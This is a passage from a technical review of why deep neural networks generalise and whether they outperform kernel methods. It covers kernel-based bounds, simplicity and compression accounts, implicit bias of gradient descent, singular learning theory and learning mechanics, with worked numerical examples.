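These values are much smaller than those based on spectral norms or the VC dimension, but a bound above 1 is still vacuous.

Li and Xu emphasise that their dimension falls as networks grow, which fits the observation that larger networks often generalise better. We can also compare networks in pairs to check whether the one with the lower dimension has the smaller generalisation gap. Among the seven MNIST widths, it does in 11 of 21 pairs, which is no better than chance, although the gaps are all small and differ little. Among the six ResNets, it does in 13 of 15 pairs, but guessing that the deeper network has the smaller gap is right in 14.

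The dimension also depends on ε, which Li and Xu choose separately for each network to minimise the bound. For ResNet-110, even the input layer has an effective rank of 0 out of 3,072, so at the chosen ε none of the directions in which the images vary count towards the dimension. Part of the fall in dimension may therefore come from a coarser ε rather than from simpler features.

Li and Xu do not prove that any kernel method does worse than a network. They compare their theory with neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory only by which networks each covers. The number of directions r_l closely resembles the effective dimension in the theory of kernel ridge regression, so kernels whose eigenvalues fall quickly also have small error bounds.

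### Following the kernel along the training path

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, start from a formula like the one that Guo and colleagues extended, which writes a trained network as a kernel predictor. Their kernel compares how two examples affect the weights over the whole of training:

K_T(z, z′) = ∫ ∇ℓ(w_t, z)·∇ℓ(w_t, z′) dt.

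Here z is an input with its label, ℓ is its loss, w_t are the weights at time t, and the integral runs from 0 to T, the end of training. Because this kernel depends on the training set, the usual bounds for a fixed kernel do not apply directly.

Chen and colleagues solve this by showing that the kernel depends only slightly on any one example. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that its slope and curvature in the weights are bounded, which excludes ReLU networks. Replacing one of n examples then changes the trained weights by at most a constant times (e^(βT) − 1)/n, where β is the limit on curvature. When T is not too large, different training sets therefore lead to similar kernels, and the class of functions that training can produce is fairly small. The main term in their bound on the gap is

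Γ = (2/n) √(R̂(w₀) − R̂(w_T)) × √(Σᵢ ∫ ‖∇ℓ(w_t, zᵢ)‖² dt).

The bound is small if the gradients for individual examples shrink quickly during training. When labels are random, the network has to fit each example separately, so the gradients stay large for longer and Γ increases.

In their experiments, Γ followed the actual gap well. When they trained a two-layer network on 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs, both Γ and the gap rose at first and then levelled off. Γ also rose when they made more of the labels random. A standard norm-based bound for the same network was 12,557, far above Γ. For a ResNet trained by SGD on all of CIFAR-10, Γ again rose and fell with the gap.

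However, Γ is only part of the guarantee. Another term, 3√(ln(4n/δ)/(2n)), is about 0.12 for 4,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A third term accounts for how the kernel differs between training sets, and it may not shrink if the training time grows in proportion to n. For SGD, the extra term is of order T/√n, so the theorem gives no guarantee for long training on CIFAR-10, even though Γ remains informative there.

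Chen and colleagues also use Γ to compare networks with kernels. Their target is a single-index model with Gaussian inputs, in which the output is a polynomial of degree p along one unknown direction, with information exponent s. For a two-layer network trained in two stages, Γ goes to zero once the number of examples n is well above d^(s/2+2), whereas a kernel needs about d^p examples.

This shows an advantage for the network on some polynomials but not all. For z³ − 3z, both s and p are 3, so the network's bound requires more than d^3.5 examples, while a kernel needs only d³. With 1,000 variables, that is about 3 × 10¹⁰ examples against 10⁹. For Hermite polynomials, the network's bound is lower than the kernel's count only above degree four. At degree six, it is about 10¹⁵ examples against 10¹⁸. Earlier results on SGD give much lower counts for networks, so the network compares poorly at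 low degrees because of the bound.

A small gap does not guarantee a low error, so showing the advantage also requires a proof that the network learns the hidden direction. Chen and colleagues take that proof from earlier work. It concerns a ReLU network, which does not satisfy the general theorem's smoothness assumption.

The shape of the data also affects how easily a network can memorise. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* studies two-layer ReLU networks trained to solutions where the loss is flat enough for gradient descent to remain stable. If the inputs lie near the surface of a sphere, a neuron's boundary can cut off a small cap containing a single example, so the network can fit that label without affecting the others. The bounds therefore get worse as the inputs concentrate near the sphere. If the inputs lie in a mixture of low-dimensional balls, the bounds depend on the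 dimension of the balls instead of the number of variables. But Kpotufe proved that nearest neighbours can also adapt to low-dimensional inputs, so this property does not distinguish networks from local averaging.

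## Why do researchers not agree on one explanation?

Researchers disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) separate two of these in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* The first is why a network with more weights than training examples predicts well at all, when it could fit the same data in countless ways that predict badly on new data. The second is why some methods that work predict better than others. The comparison between networks and kernels falls under the second question, but most of the well-known accounts address the first, so an account can be right about networks without explaining why they predict better than kernels.

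### A preference for short descriptions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that error bounds several decades old already explain most of what people find puzzling about networks. On this view, a learner can allow every function, rather than only a small class, as long as it prefers the simpler ones among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

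Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on an equal constant term. The fit uses higher powers only when the data require them, so if the data lie on a straight line, it uses only the first two coefficients. Wilson compared a 15th-degree polynomial of this kind with a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial. On three targets of varying complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two at every sample size.

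A network counts as simple here if it compresses to a small file, as in the compression bounds of the previous section. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had found a formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple, and Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure. Larger networks often compress to smaller files after training, so they often count as simpler by this measure. The best compression bound he cites for CIFAR-10 limits a network's error to 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

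That is a respectable guarantee, but it doesn't show that the network does better than kernels, because the best fixed kernel in the second section had a measured error of about 9%. Wilson also reproduces harmless overfitting with polynomials and with Gaussian processes, the Bayesian form of kernel regression, so harmless overfitting cannot be what separates networks from kernels. He accepts this, and thinks representation learning, his term for feature learning, is largely what sets networks apart. He writes that it is "not entirely clear" why they do it so efficiently.

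### A preference built into the architecture

Mingard and colleagues argue that the preference comes from the architecture and exists before any training. A network with randomly drawn weights computes some function f. The probability P(f) of getting each function is a Bayesian prior, and experiments suggest that it falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description.

A rough calculation shows why an exponential fall is about the right strength. Suppose the target function assigns a 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, and we know 64 of the labels. About 2ᴷ functions have a shortest description of K bits, and we give each a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ. A function unrelated to the target fits the 64 known labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the wrong functions that fit have a total weight of about 2⁻⁶⁴ for each value of K, or 2⁻⁵⁷ over all 128 values. A target with a 30-bit description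 has weight 2⁻³⁰, which is over 100 million times as much. A target that needs 100 bits has far less weight than the wrong functions, so the learner will miss it. With no preference for short descriptions, the target is one of 2⁶⁴ functions that fit equally well.

Mingard and colleagues tested this on the same 128-input problem, using fully connected tanh networks with ten layers of 40 neurons. They varied the strength of the preference for simple functions by changing the spread of the random weights. They trained each network on 64 inputs until it made no mistakes, then measured its error on the other 64. Networks with widely spread weights had a weaker preference and did much worse on simple targets. Every network did badly on very complex targets. Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but this was not enough to offset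 the number of complex functions.

Larger initial weights can also push training towards the lazy regime, so the prior may not be the only thing that differed in the experiment. However, Mingard and colleagues used the prior and the data, with no model of training, to predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and their predictions matched the main trends.

### Simple in which language?

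Both accounts measure simplicity by the length of a description, which depends on the language used. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines the theory behind them, in which an ideal predictor weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its shortest program. Changing the programming language changes all these lengths by at most a constant. But the constant depends on the two languages, and for any particular function, a suitable choice of language can make the difference as large as we like.

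Sterkenburg also doubts that the ideal predictor works because it favours simplicity. The predictor averages over hypotheses, giving hypothesis i a weight wᵢ. Its total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most log₂(1/wᵢ). This bound is small whenever the true hypothesis has a reasonable weight, whether or not it has a short program. If that weight is 2⁻³⁰, for example, the predictor loses at most 30 bits more than the true hypothesis over any amount of data.

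The simplicity account therefore depends on the empirical claim that the functions networks tend to learn are also the ones that tend to describe real data. Wilson cites evidence that both tend to be compressible. If so, researchers still need to identify which functions networks are more likely to learn than kernel methods are, and the length of a program in a general-purpose language is too coarse a measure for that.

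*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes the idea more testable by treating learning as two-part compression. The learner minimises the total length of its model and the corrections the model needs on the training data. Suppose one feature takes 50 bits to describe and gives the right binary label 90% of the time, while another takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the first takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the first gives the shorter total below about 2,000 examples and the second above. The paper emphasises this dependence on the amount of data. The features a kernel method favours also change with sample size, because its threshold κ falls as examples accumulate, so a shift alone would not distinguish neural networks from kernel methods.

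### Does the optimiser supply the preference?

Many theorists credit gradient descent instead. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a widespread belief that gradient-based training tends to find solutions that generalise well, even without an explicit penalty. The clearest cases are deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function.

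Consider the smallest such network, f(x) = abx, and a target sx, where x has an average square of one. Write p for the product ab. If a and b start equal, gradient descent in very small steps gives

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

The product starts at a small value p₀ and reaches half its target s after a time of about ln(s/p₀)/(2s). With p₀ = 10⁻⁶, that time is 6.9 for a component of strength s = 1 and 58 for one of strength 0.1. When the network has half-learned the strong component, the weak one has grown only from one millionth to four millionths. In ordinary linear regression, dp/dt = s − p, and both components are half-learned at time 0.69.

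Networks with layered weights therefore learn strong components one at a time during training. Simon and colleagues report the same pattern across many solvable models, and note that small initial weights, extra depth, noisier gradients and weight decay all strengthen it. If the strong components are signal and the weak ones mostly noise, this pattern improves predictions. Unlike the earlier accounts, this account also gives a reason for networks to differ from kernel methods, which learn each component at a rate set before training. But the proofs mostly concern linear networks, which can represent only linear functions.

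In 2023, Chiang and colleagues challenged explanations based on the training algorithm with an experiment they called guess and check. They drew weights at random until the network fitted the training data. According to Wilson, these networks generalised about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. He also cites an earlier result that large networks trained without the randomness of small batches did nearly as well as those trained with it. Wilson concludes that good solutions greatly outnumber bad ones, so an optimiser would find a bad one only if it were designed to.

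A short calculation shows part of the reason. A function with error rate ε fits m independent examples with probability at most e^(−mε). Suppose one random parameter setting in a million fits 100 examples. Settings with an error above 20% fit them with probability at most e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, so on average they make up no more than about 0.2% of the settings that fit. So if guessing settings at random finds one that fits reasonably soon, that setting is nearly always a good predictor. The argument holds for any model, including one with fixed features.

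The same calculation shows why the experiment cannot settle the question for large problems. If the target is a network with 100 weights, each taking one of 16 values, and we guess at random among networks of the same form, about one guess in 10¹²⁰ reproduces the target. A setting with an error above 3% has a probability below 10⁻¹³⁰ of fitting 10,000 examples, so almost every setting that fits them is accurate. But nobody could make enough guesses to find one, and the fact that most settings that fit are accurate does not explain how gradient descent reaches one.

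**Width and depth.** *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies guess and check on matrix factorisation, in which the learner recovers a large table of numbers from a few measurements by writing it as a product of matrices. It proves that widening the matrices makes guess and check generalise worse but does not have the same effect on gradient descent. Greater depth helps guess and check. The debate continued with *Deep lifts* (2026), whose title includes the claim that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

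The result on width has a close parallel in kernel theory. With the standard scaling, the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the NNGP kernel. Guess and check keeps only the random networks that fit the data, and averaging their predictions gives kernel regression with that fixed kernel. So for very wide networks with this scaling, the architecture's prior cannot explain an advantage over all fixed kernels. Narrower networks, or priors with smaller output weights, could behave differently.

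### Compositional targets

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues look for the explanation in the target functions. Any function that a computer can evaluate quickly is a composition of simple pieces, because the computer takes a limited number of steps and each step combines only a few values. Deep networks can represent such compositions with few weights. The best evidence is Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, from the sixth section, that the best-fitting deep network escapes the curse of dimensionality on compositional targets while linear estimators do not.

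But nearly everything we might want to learn has this form, including targets that no known method can learn efficiently, such as the functions that encryption relies on. Composition explains why a suitable network of moderate size exists, but not why training finds it, as parity showed in the seventh section.

### The geometry of the loss

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, starts from the volume V(ε) of weight settings whose average loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. If the model can represent the true distribution, a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss is about λ/n after n training examples. In an ordinary statistical model with p independent parameters, λ is p/2, but in a network it can be much smaller.

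The network f(x) = b(a·x) with ten inputs has 11 weights. It approximates the zero function whenever b is close to zero, so V(ε) is of order ε^(1/2). It approximates a given non-zero linear function only when all ten products baⱼ are close to the right values, so V(ε) is of order ε⁵. For ε = 0.0001, the volumes are roughly 10⁻² and 10⁻²⁰, ignoring constants. The network is therefore strongly biased towards the simpler function, and a Bayesian learner needs about a tenth as many examples to learn it as to learn the non-zero one.

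With ten fixed features, the loss has the same bowl shape around every target, so λ is 5 for both functions. A kernel can still favour some functions through its eigenvalues, but these eigenvalues do not depend on where the solution lies. Singular learning theory thus gives a reason for networks and fixed-feature models to differ.

*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and objectives, and that a useful replacement will probably build on singular learning theory. That theory still has two gaps. First, the theorem on λ/n concerns Bayesian learners, and nobody has proved that gradient descent visits regions of weight space in proportion to their volume. Second, a large volume implies that a network favours a function, but it doesn't imply that the function is right for photographs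 or language.

### A mechanics of training

Simon and colleagues would rather predict what networks typically do than prove worst-case guarantees. They call this programme learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. They want a theory that starts from the equations of training and makes quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. They expect it to describe aggregate quantities, as the gas laws do, rather than individual weights.

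One of their best examples is the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction. On a quadratic loss with curvature c, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. The distance grows if c exceeds 2/η, so for η = 0.01 the limit is 200. When people train real networks on the full dataset at each step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising. Oscillations in the steep direction push the weights towards flatter regions, and calculations based on this effect closely match measured training paths.

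Other predictions are useful in practice. The theory of wide networks led to rules for scaling the weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a small network also work on a large one. According to Simon and colleagues, finding a general benefit of finite size that we could not get in any other way would refute the common working belief that finite networks approximate infinite ones.

Progress on test error has been slower. The error of large networks falls as a power law in the amount of data. Simon and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no framework could reliably predict the exponents of these power laws in realistic settings, although they saw recent progress. Their solvable models with rich training predict an advantage over kernels, but only for simple, artificial data. The programme also does not aim to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned.

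The LessWrong post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* (April 2026) sets a stricter standard. After Nagarajan and Kolter's result, it argues, an explanation must depend on both the data and the training algorithm, and must give up bounding the worst function in a class. It must also allow for irregularities near the training points while still capturing the simpler pattern that makes predictions accurate. The post concludes that nobody has such an explanation yet. Its author was also sceptical of learning mechanics, but became slightly more positive within days, after reading more of the work on infinitely wide networks that learn features. This change of view applied to that line of work and did not extend to the older error bounds.

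### Signal and noise along the training path

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) try to cover rich training directly. Like Guo, He and Morel in the eighth section, they follow the NTK as it changes during training. They divide the possible combinations of training errors into a signal channel, which training reduces, and a reservoir, which it leaves unchanged.

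A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, illustrates this. It starts at w = 0 and trains on two examples, both with x = 1, whose labels are 3 and 1. The errors, 3 and 1, split into a shared part, 2 and 2, and an opposing part, 1 and −1. The opposing parts cancel in the gradient, so training moves w to 2 and stops. The disagreement between the labels remains in the training error, but it cannot affect any prediction because it never moved the weight. Litman and Guo prove that in any network with smooth activations, errors in the reservoir likewise have no effect on new cases.

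But in a network with more weights than examples, training can usually reduce every combination of errors, so the reservoir is empty. If the network fits every noisy label, no training error remains, and none of the noise is in the reservoir. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the case that puzzled people most. It is more useful for runs that stop early, when training has hardly reduced some combinations of errors.

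For noise inside the signal channel, Litman and Guo compare rates. Over a training time T with step size η and batches of b examples, a real signal moves predictions by an amount of order T, while noise moves them by about

T/√n + √(ηT/b).

With T = 100, η = 0.01, b = 100 and n = 10,000, the signal contributes about 100 and the noise about 1.1, ignoring constants. The term T/√n depends on the assumption that replacing training examples hardly changes the relevant gradients. A network that memorises individual examples could violate this, so we are assuming part of what we want to explain.

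A third theorem states that, under squared loss, a linear map converts the change in training predictions exactly into the change in test predictions, however much the kernel changes. Some linear map can always convert one non-zero vector into another, so the theorem's contribution is a method for calculating this one from the kernels along the training path. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, the calculated and actual changes in test predictions had a correlation of 0.991. The method requires a finished training run and works equally well for a network that has learned nothing useful, so it cannot predict when a network will outperform its initial kernel.

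The theory also led to a new training rule that uses no validation data. It updates a weight only if the squared average of its gradient over a batch of b examples exceeds σ²/(b − 1), where σ² is the variance of the gradient between examples. With 101 examples and σ = 1, the average must be larger than 0.1 in magnitude. Litman and Guo report that the rule made grokking, a late jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, happen five times sooner. This supports their view that separating consistent gradients from inconsistent ones matters, but it is not evidence about kernels, which the theory treats as a special case.

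### What should count as an explanation?

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) states that a tight guarantee on realistic problems would be ideal but appears out of reach. It proposes weaker tests for a theory: a single account should explain both memorisation and generalisation, the gap it predicts between training and test error should shrink with more data, and it should not depend on details such as the choice of ReLU. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* is more pessimistic. It compares training a network to teaching a student a skill, and its author suspects that no full theory exists.

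None of these tests mentions kernels. The table shows what each account offers and what could make networks differ from kernels under it.

| Account | What it offers | Possible source of a difference from fixed kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | a guarantee for one trained predictor | none, as the bound treats all predictors alike |
| Architecture as prior | a prediction of which functions are likely | none for very wide networks with standard scaling |
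| Optimiser | a mechanism | strong components grow first |
| Compositional targets | a guarantee for the best-fitting network | few weights can represent the intermediate steps |
| Singular learning theory | a guarantee for Bayesian learners | simple functions fill more of the weight space |
| Learning mechanics | average-case predictions | features change in rich training |
| Signal channel and reservoir | an analysis of a finished run | the kernel changes during training |

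Wilson's account can reasonably satisfy someone who wants a certificate for a trained network, but not someone who wants to predict whether a network will beat a kernel. Göring and colleagues make the related complaint that current theories of feature learning are not a sufficient foundation for a theory of generalisation.

The accounts also differ in what they assume about data. A compression bound requires only that the examples be independent, but it is small only if a compressible network fits the data, and it can't be used to predict when one will. Proofs about gradient descent show when training will succeed, but they assume Gaussian inputs or data generated by random grammars. Researchers who want a mechanism prefer these proofs, while those who distrust the assumptions prefer compression bounds.

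Some of the disagreement is open to evidence, because the accounts make different predictions in at least three cases.

How easily a network learns a target can depend more on the path that training can follow than on the length of the target's description. Specifying the parity of ten unknown digits out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. Specifying a staircase that brings in the same ten digits one at a time takes about 100, because the order matters too. If training simply favoured targets with short descriptions, the parity would be easier to learn. But one-pass SGD should learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to the total number of digits, while the conjectured number for the parity is about 10²⁷.

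The architecture's prior can't fully explain why very wide networks generalise well. If it did, sampling weights at random until the network fits the training data would give predictions as good as gradient descent's at any width. At infinite width with standard scaling, random sampling is a fixed kernel method and needs about a billion examples to learn a three-step staircase function in 1,000 variables, while gradient descent in the rich regime needs about a thousand. The comparison is still open for deep networks of ordinary width, because random sampling is too slow to run on realistic tasks.

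In the dog-and-horse experiment of Vyas and colleagues, the network's learning curve had a better exponent than that of its infinite-width NTK. Kernel theory can estimate the NTK's exponent from the kernel and the data. An explanation of the networks' advantage should be able to calculate the network's exponent before training, but none of those in the table can yet do so for real images.
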